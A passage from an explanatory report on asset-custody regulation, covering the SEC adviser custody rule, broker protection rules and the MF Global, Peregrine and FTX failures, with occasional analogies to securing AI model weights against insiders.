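| Bank as custodian of a feeder fund | In name. Banks such as HSBC's Luxembourg company delegated custody to Madoff | Yes, if the bank had held the shares itself |
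| Strict liability for a sub-custodian's losses | Not across Europe until after the fraud | Not directly, but banks would have had more reason to check |

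## The present custody rule and its first tests, 2009 to 2013

In December 2009 the SEC again amended the advisers' custody rule, Rule 206(4)-2. The amendment brought back much of the checking that the 2003 version had dropped in favour of the custodian's quarterly statement. The amended rule is still in force, and its main terms are unchanged in the SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2025).

Besides Madoff's fraud, SEC (2010) cites a string of smaller cases as reasons for the rule, including that of Charles Ganz, who owned the advisory firm Stratum Wealth Management. The SEC alleged that over nearly a year he took more than $400,000 from the account of a client whose assets were held by an independent custodian throughout, spent the money on himself and falsified the client's statements.

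The SEC received more than 1,300 comment letters, about 1,100 of them form letters or close copies from small advisory firms. Almost every adviser who wrote complained about the cost of examinations. The SEC kept the main requirements, made exceptions, and acknowledged that no set of rules would prevent every fraud.

### Custody as a power

The rule, which SEC (2011) sets out in full, makes it a fraudulent act for a registered adviser to have custody of client funds or securities unless the adviser meets a list of conditions. An adviser who misses one condition breaks the rule even if all client assets are accounted for.

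The amended rule kept the core of the 2003 definition of custody, which covers having authority to take client assets as well as holding them. An adviser has custody if a general power of attorney lets him withdraw a client's assets. He also has custody if he holds any position that gives him legal ownership of the assets or access to them, such as trustee of a trust or general partner of an investment fund. Some advisers told the SEC that they acted as trustees only as a convenience to existing clients, often for no separate fee. The SEC still treated them as having custody, because a trustee can usually access the trust's assets and misuse them.

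Under the 2009 version, an adviser also has custody if a related person holds client assets in connection with his advice. Related persons include companies that control the adviser, that he controls, or that share an owner with him. The rule presumes that anyone with at least 25 per cent of a corporation's votes controls it, and that a firm's senior executives control the firm. An adviser therefore cannot avoid the rule by putting the assets in a sister company.

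This definition would apply easily to a laboratory. An executive who can order an engineer to copy model weights has authority to obtain possession of them, even if the executive has never opened a weights file.

### The custodian and its statements

An adviser with custody must still normally use a qualified custodian, and the eligible kinds of institution are the same as in 2003. Futures brokers qualify only for the money and securities connected with futures trades, and foreign financial institutions qualify only if they keep clients' assets separate from their own. If the custodian puts several clients' assets in one account, the account must be in the adviser's name as agent or trustee for those clients.

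An adviser who undergoes a surprise examination can no longer send clients his own quarterly statements in place of the custodian's. He must have a reasonable basis, "after due inquiry", for believing that the custodian sends a statement to each client. A few commenters said that some clients wanted to keep their identities from the custodian, but the SEC thought that a contract could protect their privacy and that recent frauds had made statements sent directly by the custodian more valuable.

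An adviser makes due inquiry if he receives a copy of each statement that the custodian sends to clients. Merely checking that the statements are available on the custodian's website is not enough, because an adviser who does only that doesn't know whether any client has received or opened them. If he also sends his own statements, he must urge the client in each one to compare it with the custodian's.

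### One surprise examination, step by step

The SEC had relied on surprise examinations since 1962, and its 1966 instructions required accountants to verify every client asset. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Independent Public Accountant Engagements Performed Pursuant to Rule 206(4)-2* (2010) replaced those instructions and let accountants check a sample.

Suppose the teacher's adviser can sign cheques for 60 clients, who all use the same bank. He has a written agreement with an independent accountant for a yearly surprise examination. Last year she came in October. This year she picks the close of business on 9 June and tells him only when she is ready to start.

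She asks him for records of every client account in his custody, including which custodian holds it. She also asks for accounts that closed during the year or have a zero balance, because an emptied account would be among them. She selects 20 clients from these records, including the teacher, and gets the record of every purchase, sale, deposit and withdrawal in their accounts since October.

Next she writes to the bank and asks what it held for each of the 20 on 9 June, and in whose name. She also writes to the clients to ask what they believe they own and what they have paid in or taken out since October. If a client doesn't reply, she has to look for other evidence.

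Suppose the teacher started with $400,000 and her investments have not changed in value. The adviser's records show he withdrew $38,000 to pay her bills, leaving $362,000, and the bank confirms that balance. But the teacher replies that her bills came to about $8,000. The adviser wrote himself a cheque for the other $30,000 and recorded it as a roof repair.

The bank's figure matched the adviser's because the adviser had used a power he did have, and the bank had recorded the payment correctly. Only the teacher could say that the roof was sound. A weights custodian's records might likewise match a laboratory's even after an improper grant of access, so someone outside the laboratory would have to know what each grant was for.

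The accountant must report a material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day, as under the 2003 rule. A material discrepancy is material non-compliance with the custody rule or with the rule on keeping records of client transactions. A false entry for $30,000 would probably qualify. She must also file her report with a form called ADV-E within 120 days of the date she chose, in this case by 7 October. In the report she gives her opinion on whether a qualified custodian held the assets properly on 9 June and whether the adviser had kept the required records since the previous examination.

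The adviser might dismiss the accountant before then. If he does, or if she resigns, she has four business days to file a statement explaining any problems with the scope or procedure of her work. Some commenters wanted these statements kept private, or not required when the accountant left for a harmless reason. The SEC refused because a client might want to know that an adviser kept changing accountants.

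Sampling makes the examination cheaper, but it can miss thefts. If the accountant picks 20 of 60 clients at random and the adviser has robbed only one, she has a one-in-three chance of picking that client. If he has robbed three, her chance of picking at least one of them rises to about 71 per cent. The examination also does not test whether the adviser has valued investments correctly, which the SEC considered a separate matter from custody.

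The adviser chooses and pays the accountant, who must meet the SEC's standards of independence. SEC staff said in December 2011 that the firm that regularly audits an adviser's books may also perform the surprise examination, on certain conditions. This saves the adviser the expense of teaching a second firm about the business, but it also makes the adviser a bigger customer of the first.

### When the adviser owns the custodian

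In 2009 the SEC asked whether it should ban advisers from using themselves or a related company as custodian. Some commenters favoured a ban, but many opposed it. Brokerage firms argued that an independent custodian would be impractical for popular small-investor accounts that combine advice and trading in one service. The SEC worried that such accounts might disappear under a ban. It recommended independent custodians as "a best practice whenever feasible" and imposed two further checks on advisers who did not use one.

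First, the accountant who performs the surprise examination must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to oversee auditors, and her firm must be subject to the Board's regular inspections. Madoff's auditor had escaped his profession's own reviews.

The other check is an annual internal control report, in which an accountant of the same standing gives an opinion on the custodian's safeguards. The accountant tests whether the custodian authenticates the documents that open or change an account, whether someone has authorised each withdrawal, and whether clients receive accurate statements. The opinion must cover both the design of these controls and how well they worked over a period of time.

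The SEC required both checks because a surprise examination alone would depend partly on what the related custodian told the accountant. In the earlier example, the teacher's adviser owns the brokerage, steals $150,000 and has the brokerage send her a statement that still shows $400,000. An accountant who asks the brokerage to confirm the balance will get the same false figure.

For this reason, the accountant who writes the internal control report must verify that the brokerage's records of client assets match those of a custodian outside the group, such as DTC. She can ask DTC directly about a selection of the holdings, or check that the figures the brokerage compares its records against came unaltered from DTC. The theft would then appear as a gap between the shares the brokerage owes its customers and the shares it has.

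If an internal control report finds weaknesses, the accountant performing the surprise examination must consider whether she can still trust what the custodian tells her. Charles Schwab, a large custodian, urged the SEC to require these reports from all qualified custodians, but the SEC required them only when the custodian is the client's adviser or is related to that adviser.

### The exceptions

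The amended rule leaves out several groups. The table gives the position for the most common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Surprise examination? | Internal control report? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent custodian; the adviser can only deduct his fees | No | No |
| Independent custodian; the adviser is a trustee or has power of attorney | Yes | No |
| Independent custodian; the adviser runs a fund whose investors receive audited accounts | No, the audit replaces it | No |
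| The adviser or a related company is the custodian | Yes | Yes |
| Related custodian that is "operationally independent" of the adviser | No | Yes |

Most commenters asked for the exception for advisers who can only deduct their fees. Such an adviser might take $6,000 from the teacher instead of $4,000, but she can see the deduction on the bank's statement. The surprise examination would not help much, because it verifies what clients own, not whether a fee is correct.

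Funds have an exception because a fund's auditor already confirms its holdings and its investors' stakes, and also tests how the adviser has valued the investments. The adviser knows roughly when the audit will happen but not which transactions the auditor will pick. Investors receive the audited accounts once a year but no statements from the custodian. The SEC admitted that this protection might not be enough and told its staff to look for a remedy.

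Some private investments are recorded only in the issuing company's own books, so the rule does not require a qualified custodian for them. Several commenters wanted to exclude them from the accountant's surprise examination too, since nobody can easily sell such an investment without the company's consent. The SEC included them because clients would otherwise have little way to find out whether the investments existed, and the accountant now normally checks with the company.

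The exception for operational independence is harder to justify. An adviser qualifies only if its staff have no access to the assets and no power to direct them to others for the adviser's benefit. The adviser's staff must not share premises, positions or supervisors with the custodian's staff who handle those assets, and the adviser's creditors must have no claim on the assets. The SEC reasoned that a thief at one company would then need help from inside the other, much as if the two were unrelated. The state securities regulators' model rule contains no such exception. The conditions separate the people who do the daily work, but one parent company still owns both firms and can replace the managers of either, so the conditions offer less protection against the parent's executives than against the two firms' staff.

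### A statute behind the rule

The SEC first based the custody rule on its general power to write rules against fraud by advisers. In July 2010 Congress gave the rule a more specific legal basis in the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. The act added section 223 to the Advisers Act, which requires registered advisers to take whatever steps the SEC prescribes to safeguard client assets in their custody, including verification by an independent accountant.

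The SEC's *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023), which proposed widening the rule, recounts earlier testimony to Congress. The law professor John Coffee told senators that a custodian would carry out an adviser's orders to buy and sell but would not hand him the proceeds, which would stop him from paying old investors with new investors' money. The hedge fund manager James Chanos complained that the rule covered only funds and securities, which left out real estate and some contracts. Earlier drafts of the law used the same narrow wording, but section 223 refers to "client assets".

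Even the broader phrase would not cover model weights, because a laboratory is not an investment adviser and owns its own weights. The SEC therefore could not create a weights custodian under section 223, and Congress would need to pass another law.

### Compliance and cost by 2013

In March 2013 the SEC warned advisers that its examiners had found custody problems in about a third of recent examinations that uncovered significant deficiencies (SEC, 2013). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Significant Custody Violations* (2013) puts the number of examinations with custody problems at about 140, which implies some 420 with significant deficiencies in all. As a lawyer notes in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Risk Alert and Investor Bulletin on Investment Adviser Custody Rule*, the SEC did not give a percentage of all the firms it had inspected, so the one-third figure cannot be used as a rate of non-compliance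 among advisers in general.

Some advisers did not realise that they had custody, although they acted as trustees or signed cheques for clients. Others skipped the surprise examination, or mixed the money of clients, employees and the firm in one account. Some could not show that they had good reason to believe clients were receiving the custodian's statements. The SEC's examiners referred some cases for enforcement and let other advisers correct their procedures. Custody was still one of the five most common topics in the SEC's letters to deficient advisers in early 2017, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Risk Alert* (2017), which described a sample of more than 1,000 examinations.

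Congress had also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to find out what the rule cost. GAO's *Investment Advisers* (2013) counted 9,982 advisers registered with the SEC in April 2013. Of these, 4,446 reported custody for reasons other than deducting fees, and together held custody of more than $14 trillion. Only 1,321 said they underwent surprise examinations. Another 169 relied at least partly on the exception for operationally independent custodians, among them companies in the Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo groups. Many of the remaining 2,956 probably ran funds that had an annual audit instead.

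The Investment Adviser Association had estimated that an examination would cost each of its members between $20,000 and $300,000, but it assumed that accountants would still have to verify every asset. The SEC assumed sampling and expected an average cost of $10,000 for small advisers, $20,000 for medium ones and $125,000 for large ones. GAO found that 12 advisers actually paid between $3,500 and $31,000, and half of them paid less than $12,000. It had chosen advisers near the middle of each size group, so the sample provides little evidence about the largest firms.

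Advisers also spent staff time on the rule. One hired a law firm to interpret it and a part-time employee who spent six months working out which accounts were in the adviser's custody. Internal control reports cost much more. The SEC estimated an average cost of $250,000, and accounting firms told GAO that their clients might pay between $25,000 and $500,000, although some custodians already needed such reports for institutional customers.

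The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the thefts that the prospect of an examination prevented. Accountants found about 100 advisers in material breach of the rule between March 2010, when the amendments took effect, and July 2013, when GAO published its report. SEC staff used these findings to decide which advisers to inspect.

GAO also heard about a weakness that remains whatever the date of the examination. The accountant gets the list of accounts from the adviser, and an adviser who is robbing a client can leave that client off it. Officials at one accounting firm said that no test could show with certainty whether a list was complete. SEC staff added that a determined thief might not register, admit to having custody or hire an accountant. The problem would be worse for an inspector of model weights, because an unlisted copy could be on any machine with enough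 storage.

### How brokers must hold customers' assets

The advisers' rule depends on the custodian being sound. When the custodian is a brokerage, its soundness rests largely on Rule 15c3-3, the customer protection rule, which the SEC adopted in 1972 after several brokerages had failed with customers' cash and securities tied up in the firms' own businesses. A brokerage lends money, borrows shares and trades for itself, so it has more uses for customers' assets than a bank's custody department does.

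The rule treats securities and cash differently. A brokerage must keep possession or control of securities that customers have fully paid for. It can hold them itself or at an approved place such as DTC, where no lender has a claim on them. If the teacher's account holds $380,000 of fully paid shares and $20,000 in cash, the brokerage may not pledge any of the shares for a loan of its own. If she borrows $50,000 against them, it may pledge shares worth up to 140 per cent of her debt, or $70,000, to finance the loan. The other $310,000 must stay under its control.

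Under the rule, the brokerage can pool the teacher's cash with other customers' cash. It adds up what it owes all its customers and subtracts, with some adjustments, what they owe it. If it owes them $900 million and they owe it $600 million, it must keep at least $300 million in a special reserve account at a bank. The bank agrees in writing that the money is for customers and that the bank has no claim on it. The brokerage can lend one customer's cash to another, but it can't use the cash to pay salaries or bet on bonds. Most firms did the calculation once a week in this period.

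However, the brokerage does its own calculations and instructs the bank. Madoff's firm was a registered broker subject to Rule 15c3-3, but the rule did not help clients whose shares existed only in false records. In 2013 the SEC tightened the checks on brokers' reports. According to GAO's *Broker Dealer Reports* (2013), auditors of brokers would have to follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and brokers that carry customer accounts would have to let regulators review the documentation behind their auditors' reports.

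### MF Global: staff who could move the money

Futures brokers work under a separate law, the Commodity Exchange Act, and a separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The act requires them to keep customers' money separate from their own at all times. Two futures brokers failed within nine months of each other, and both were qualified custodians for the money backing futures trades.

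MF Global was a large broker run by Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and former governor of New Jersey. Under him it bet about $6.3 billion on European government bonds. In late October 2011 it reported a big loss, rating agencies downgraded it, and its lenders and trading partners wanted cash.

The firm had separate, labelled bank accounts for customers' money. Like other futures brokers, it kept some of its own money in them as a cushion in case a customer failed to cover a loss, and it could lawfully withdraw any surplus. Its staff therefore had routine authority to move money out, and whether a transfer was legal depended on a calculation of how much of the balance belonged to customers. The firm reported that calculation to its regulators on the next business day.

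In its last week MF Global withdrew more than the surplus to meet its own needs. On Friday 28 October its staff moved $200 million out of a customer account and used $175 million of it to cover an overdraft at JPMorgan Chase in London. JPMorgan asked for written assurance that the transfers were lawful but never received it. Early on Monday, while another broker was negotiating to buy the firm, MF Global admitted that customers' money was missing. The buyer pulled out, and MF Global filed for bankruptcy the same day.

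The trustee who liquidated the brokerage estimated a shortfall of about $1.6 billion, including some $700 million tied up in Britain. He eventually recovered enough to repay customers in full, but some waited more than two years. SIPC, which had advanced money to Madoff's victims, does not cover futures accounts. Corzine told Congress that he had never intended anyone to misuse customers' money. No one faced criminal charges, but Corzine settled with the CFTC in 2017, paying $5 million and accepting a lifetime ban from working as a registered futures professional.

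Separate accounts did not prevent the loss because people inside the firm could empty them. The CFTC later required a senior officer to approve in writing, in advance, any withdrawal for the firm's own use that exceeded 25 per cent of the cushion in one day, and to notify regulators. This approval stops a hurried clerk and leaves evidence of who was responsible, but it does much less if the senior officer wants the money. The equivalent at an AI laboratory would be requiring the chief executive to sign for his own access grants.

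### Peregrine: the bank that was a post office box

Peregrine Financial Group was a smaller futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, stole customers' money for nearly 20 years. He insisted on receiving the firm's U.S. Bank statements unopened, and he replaced them with forgeries he made on his computer and printers.

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that inspected Peregrine, wrote to the bank that supposedly held the money, a step the SEC's examiners had failed to take with Madoff. But Wasendorf had given it the address of a post office box he had rented. He collected the letters, filled in the balance he wanted, forged the bank's signature and posted them back. In 2011 the NFA received a genuine reply from the bank, showing a balance of only about $7 million. Wasendorf quickly forged a correction that put the balance above $200 million,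 and the NFA accepted it.

In 2012 the NFA switched to an electronic service that sent its questions to bank staff the service had already identified. Peregrine still had to authorise the bank to answer, and Wasendorf did so after some delay. On 9 July, before the bank answered, he tried to kill himself and left a note confessing to the fraud. The bank then confirmed that the account held about $5 million, whereas Peregrine had reported about $225 million. Wasendorf pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 50 years in prison.

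An outside confirmation is reliable only if the accountant knows who is answering. The accountant who examines the teacher's adviser should therefore find the bank's address herself instead of copying it from his files. After Peregrine, the futures regulators went further and required brokers to use banks that would give regulators direct electronic access to customer accounts. They also began comparing the balances that banks and brokers reported each day, so that a false figure might be caught within a day instead of lasting two decades.

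## FTX and the customers whose assets were kept apart, 2022 to 2024

MF Global and Peregrine misused customers' money even though American law required them to keep it separate. FTX.com, a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas, operated largely outside those rules. Sam Bankman-Fried launched it in 2019 with Gary Wang and others, and by 2022 its customers traded $10 billion to $15 billion a day.

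Bankman-Fried also owned 90 per cent of Alameda Research, a trading firm, and Wang owned the rest. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell so that other customers could always find someone to trade with. It took billions of dollars of those customers' assets. On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw, and on 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy.

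A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026). Its opinion sets out the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, as appeals courts do after a conviction. The insolvency specialist who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive had given the bankruptcy court an earlier account. In *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) said that in 40 years, including the Enron case, he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

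### Deposits into Alameda's bank accounts

When FTX opened, it had no bank accounts suitable for customers' money, according to the CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022). Suppose a customer wired $10,000 in 2019. The money went to an account that Alameda controlled, perhaps in the name of North Dimension, a subsidiary whose name didn't show the connection. An Alameda employee then credited the customer in FTX's ledger. The customer saw the full balance, but the money was in a bank account with Alameda's own.

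The bank's records were accurate, but they would not have helped him because they showed a payment to a company that was free to spend whatever was in its account. The bank that holds the teacher's savings knows that they are hers, but nobody had told Alameda's bank that this money belonged to FTX's customers.

By about August 2020, FTX had opened accounts labelled for its customers' benefit, but it left the earlier deposits with Alameda, and some customers kept wiring money there. FTX tracked this money in its ledger under the name "fiat@ftx" (fiat means government-issued currency). The balance reached as much as $8 billion, which the CFTC alleged was more than all the revenue FTX had ever earned.

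Alameda spent customers' money on trading, investments and loans to FTX's executives. When cryptocurrency prices fell in the spring of 2022 and lenders demanded repayment, Alameda took several billion dollars more. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's last chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried had told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money.

### The setting that let Alameda's balance go negative

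FTX lent to customers who wanted to make bigger bets, so its software had to stop them from losing more than they had. The software checked that an account could cover each order before carrying it out. If a borrower's losses reduced the account too much, it automatically sold the borrower's positions. FTX promoted this automatic selling to federal regulators as a way of limiting risk.

Alameda's account had different settings, which Wang and others put into the code on Bankman-Fried's orders. One, the "allow negative flag", let Alameda trade with assets it did not have, and another exempted it from automatic selling. FTX also limited how much Alameda could borrow, but when Alameda once reached the limit, Bankman-Fried had it raised to a level that Alameda would probably never reach. Wang testified that the limit was $65 billion. Unlock Blockchain quotes the SEC's allegation that the credit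 line "effectively became limitless". Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed and use it elsewhere.

Suppose FTX's customers own 1,000 bitcoin, which the exchange keeps in one pool. A customer with 2 bitcoin tries to withdraw 3, and the software blocks the withdrawal. Alameda has no bitcoin and requests 400. The software sends the coins because Alameda's account is allowed to go below zero and the amount is within its limit. The pool now contains 600 bitcoin, but every customer still sees the same balance. Nobody notices the shortfall until customers try to withdraw more than 600.

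Customers' assets can go missing without a false entry in the ledger. If customers are owed 1,000 bitcoin and Alameda owes 400, the ledger can record both debts correctly while the pool holds only 600. Madoff needed staff to invent trades, whereas FTX's software settings let Alameda take customers' assets. People at FTX also falsified records. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, Wang testified that they moved Alameda's awkwardly large debt so that it appeared under another account.

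Bankman-Fried had an innocent explanation for some of this. Exchanges do give market makers credit, which can help them place many orders at once without first depositing cash for each, and Parker accepts that FTX gave Alameda a credit line in return for its services. But the limit was beyond any plausible need, and Alameda could withdraw the assets it borrowed, with no automatic sale if its bets failed. Together, these settings gave Alameda the use of everything customers had deposited, though a reviewer shown only one of them might reasonably have approved it.

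CryptoSlate reported that a presentation by Ray's team compared Alameda's settings with those for ordinary accounts. The presentation also showed settings for a small group of people who could move funds off the exchange.

No bank, custodian, auditor or regulator had to approve any of these changes, and customers could not see them. In August 2022 Ellison was still telling the public that FTX gave Alameda no special treatment. Bankman-Fried ordered the changes and needed other executives to write the code, but those executives worked for him. FTX's Bahamian subsidiary even had a written policy, dated August 2021, that required two signatories for customer accounts and barred the company from financing itself with customers' money.

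A laboratory's access list is also a set of permissions in software. A chief executive who could have an engineer exempt one account from the usual limits would have the power that Bankman-Fried had, and the other users would notice nothing. An outside custodian would prevent this only if the exemption needed its consent and it knew who was entitled to what. If a custodian had held FTX's bitcoin but followed every transfer instruction from FTX's software, it would have sent the 400 coins to Alameda, because the software treated Alameda as a customer making a permitted withdrawal.

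### Staff who objected and auditors who signed

Some people inside the company objected. Brett Harrison, the president of the American exchange, FTX US, raised concerns about how Bankman-Fried ran the group. According to Fortune's (2023) report on the April 2023 findings of Ray's team, the company then cut his bonus drastically and an in-house lawyer told him to apologise. He refused and later resigned. Alameda fired a lawyer who had complained about its lack of controls.

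At Bankman-Fried's trial, after the money had gone, Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, testified that he had wanted to resign because he knew he was part of something "heinously criminal". He had also signed blank cheques that helped to hide the source of political donations. FTX's general counsel, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing money and was "not surprised at all" when Sun told him that the facts did not support any.

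Accounting firms had given audit opinions on the 2021 accounts of FTX.com and FTX US, but Ray told the court not to rely on those accounts. The balance sheets he inherited left out the cryptocurrency that customers had deposited, both as an asset and as a debt. FTX.com's balance sheet for 30 September 2022 listed liabilities of about $466 million. Ray's team estimated that, six weeks after that date, the exchange owed its customers $8.7 billion.

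### Who could use the private keys

Cryptocurrency moves when somebody signs a transfer with a private key, a long secret number, so anyone who knows the key can take the assets. A public ledger called a blockchain records the transfer, and no bank can reverse it.

Ray found that Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access to the digital assets of the group's main businesses. Staff used an unsecured shared email account as the master login to private keys around the world. Nobody checked FTX's records against the blockchain each day. Ray also reported that the group had used software to conceal the misuse of customers' funds.

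His team's report of April 2023 described security so careless that a much wider group than Bankman-Fried and Wang, who had authority over the assets, could have taken them. According to The Block, the team found one key, to more than $100 million of assets, stored in plain text. Transfers did not need signatures from several people, so one employee could have moved millions of dollars. TechTarget quotes the team's finding that any of the "many" employees with access to certain password stores could use some keys alone.

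On the day of the bankruptcy filing, someone transferred at least $372 million of cryptocurrency out of the group without permission. At the time, Ray's staff were moving what they could find to new offline storage. Within a week they had secured about $740 million, but they could not yet tell which of the group's businesses owned it.

### The shortfall, and what customers got back

In December 2022 the CFTC estimated that more than $8 billion in customer assets was missing. The $8.7 billion estimate followed in June 2023. According to Unchained, it included more than $6.4 billion in government currencies and stablecoins (tokens meant to stay at one dollar each) that the group had misappropriated.

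By then Ray's team had recovered about $7 billion in liquid assets (Huang and Pettigrove, 2023). Some of the group's investments later did very well, notably a stake in the AI company Anthropic that helped substantially to fund repayments (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*).

American bankruptcy law values claims as of the date the company files, which for FTX.com was 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the market. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim for about $16,900. In October 2024 the court approved a plan under which most customers could expect about 119 per cent of their claims, so this customer would receive about $20,000. That was full repayment under the law, but it would buy only about a third of a bitcoin, which by then cost more than $60,000.

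FTX's terms of service promised that customers kept ownership of their digital assets. This promise was of limited use once the exchange had mixed those assets with its own and spent many of them. A customer whose coins had been kept separate could have asked for those coins back.

Bankman-Fried argued that he had always expected to repay everyone, because Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion when he first learned how much it owed FTX. The trial judge told jurors that an honest belief in eventual repayment was no excuse for deceiving people out of their property, "even if only for a period of time". Parker agreed and held that later gains on the investments had no bearing on guilt. An adviser who takes a client's money without permission has stolen it even if he doubles it, because the client never agreed to the risk.

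### LedgerX and FTX Japan

Customers of LedgerX, an American company that FTX US bought in October 2021, did much better. LedgerX ran a market in options and other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. It was licensed by the CFTC, which requires such firms to keep customers' money separate. LedgerX had its own bank accounts, and the CFTC believed that the company had properly segregated and accounted for customers' assets throughout.

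Ray left LedgerX out of the bankruptcy because it appeared to be solvent. He also said that Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled the group's digital assets, except those of LedgerX and "certain other regulated and/or licensed subsidiaries". The cash that his team could trace included about $303 million at LedgerX and about $3 million at FTX Trading, the company behind FTX.com. Only $24 million of LedgerX's total was customers' money, and most of the rest was other cash that it could not freely spend. The group later agreed to sell LedgerX for about $50 million, according to Binance, a rival exchange.

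FTX Japan operated under some of the world's strictest rules. Japan had tightened its law after thieves emptied several exchanges, including Coincheck in 2018. Since 2020, exchanges there have had to place customers' cash in trust and keep at least 95 per cent of customers' coins offline and separate from their own. In November 2022 the Japanese regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. Its customers could withdraw their cash and coins from February 2023, while FTX.com's customers were still waiting to learn how much they had lost. Amy Castor and David Gerard, critics of the crypto industry, wrote in a post on the June 2023 report that FTX's units in Japan, Cyprus and Singapore had properly segregated their funds.

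Regulation may not be the only reason that FTX's regulated exchanges kept their customers' assets when its others did not, because the units also differed in other ways. FTX had bought LedgerX and the Japanese business, so their systems and staff did not begin with Alameda, as FTX.com's bank accounts did. They were also much smaller, so Bankman-Fried had less to gain by raiding them, and Parker describes no trial evidence suggesting that he tried and failed. The Japanese regulator's order came during the collapse, so quick action may have protected customers as much as the daily rules did. The assurance about LedgerX came from the CFTC, which was its supervisor.

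A licence was also not enough to protect customers. FTX US had registered with the Treasury and held a series of state licences to transmit money, but it went into bankruptcy with its customers' claims unpaid. The group also owned a licensed custodian, a South Dakota trust company, but that did not help customers whose deposits went elsewhere. The best evidence for the stricter rules is Ray's exception, because it concerns who had access to the assets. In at least one closely supervised business, the two men who controlled the main companies' digital assets did not control access to its assets.

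### Why the American custody rules did not stop FTX.com

The advisers' custody rule did not cover FTX, which ran a market where customers chose their own trades. Alameda did manage money, but according to Ray it traded for its owners, Bankman-Fried and Wang, so it had no clients for the rule to protect.

Rule 15c3-3, the customer protection rule, applies to registered broker-dealers, and FTX.com was not one. But the group owned two registered brokerages, which Ray believed to be solvent. The segregation rules in the Commodity Exchange Act apply mainly to firms registered with the CFTC, and the companies behind FTX.com had never registered with it in any capacity.

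FTX Trading was an Antiguan company that said it turned American customers away. The CFTC alleged that some Americans used the exchange anyway, and that important staff worked in the United States. American law can require a foreign firm to register, so FTX.com may have been breaking American rules as well as avoiding them. Either way, no American examiner was checking its wallets.

There was also a gap in the law. The CFTC supervises futures and other derivatives, but its power over ordinary trading in a commodity such as bitcoin is mostly limited to punishing fraud and manipulation. It used that power to sue Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed. Nine months before the collapse, he had told a Senate committee that FTX segregated customers' assets from its own "as a general principle". The committee had no regulator's examination of FTX.com to check this claim against.

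### An adviser that kept its fund's assets at FTX

American custody law could still apply to some of FTX's customers through their advisers. In September 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with Galois Capital, a Florida firm that had been a registered adviser to a private fund (SEC, 2024). The fund invested mainly in cryptocurrency, and Galois kept some of the fund's assets in trading accounts at FTX and other platforms, none of which was a qualified custodian. AltsWire reports that the SEC found the breach began in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed.

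The fund lost about half its assets when FTX failed. Galois agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty, which the SEC would pass on to the fund's investors. The SEC also found that Galois had misled investors about how much notice they had to give before withdrawing money. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) called this the SEC's first case over custody-rule violations involving digital assets.

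If Galois had obeyed the rule, the assets it covered would not have been at FTX. The Galois case is better evidence for outside custody than LedgerX because it involved assets that were lost. But the rule did not require anyone to check FTX before the fund's assets went there, so an adviser could ignore the rule and send them anyway. The penalty came nearly two years after the assets were lost.

The SEC's case against Galois also rested on a disputed reading of the rule, which protects clients' "funds and securities". The rule covered cryptocurrency only if the coins were one or the other, and the SEC said that some of them had been sold as securities. In its 2023 proposal, the SEC had gone further and said that the existing rule already covered most crypto assets (Browder, Littman and Passalacqua, 2024). Because Galois settled, no court ruled on whether the SEC was right.

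## Custody of a secret that can be copied: rules for crypto keys, 2019 to 2026

To obey the custody rule, Galois would have had to find a qualified custodian able to hold its fund's coins. In 2022 the law had not settled what it means to hold a coin, and the SEC is still working out an answer.

Holding a coin means knowing its private key, and several people can know the same key. The network checks the signature on a transfer but cannot check who signed it. If the teacher's bank keeps her key in its vault and a clerk photographs it, the bank's copy still works and her coins are still at her address, but the clerk can now take them at any time.

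An accountant who finds a share certificate in a vault knows that nobody else has it. If she finds a crypto key there, she can ask the bank to sign a test message with it, which proves that the bank has the key, but no test can prove that nobody else has a copy.

Keeping fewer copies of a key makes theft harder but loss more likely, and nobody can replace a lost key. The problem is worse for model weights, because a thief has what he wanted as soon as he copies them. A thief who copies a key must still move the coins, and everyone can see that on the blockchain.

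### Asking brokers for proof

Brokers faced this question first, because Rule 15c3-3 requires them to keep possession or control of the securities their customers have paid for. In July 2019 the SEC's staff issued a joint statement on blockchain securities with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the NASD. They warned that a broker with the private key might not be able to show that no one else had a copy and could move the security without the broker's consent. Having the key might also not let the broker reverse a mistaken or fraudulent transfer. The staff described ways for brokers to arrange trades without holding the securities, but no way to hold them that would satisfy the rule.

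In December 2020 the SEC offered brokers a way to hold blockchain securities, for a trial period of five years. A broker could count as having control of them if it dealt in almost nothing else, so that a lost key could not bring down a firm that also held customers' ordinary shares. It had to study each blockchain's weaknesses and plan for malfunctions and for its own closure. It still had to demonstrate exclusive control, but it could do so through written procedures that matched the industry's best practice. Examiners can inspect those procedures, even though nobody can confirm that a key has never been copied.

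According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Withdraws Statement on Broker-Dealer Custody of Digital Asset Securities* (2025), the industry found the conditions of the 2020 framework onerous, especially the limit on other business. Apparently only two firms registered, and their operations have been small. In May 2025 the SEC's staff withdrew the 2019 statement and told brokers they did not have to follow the 2020 framework.

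### A custodian that has to take part

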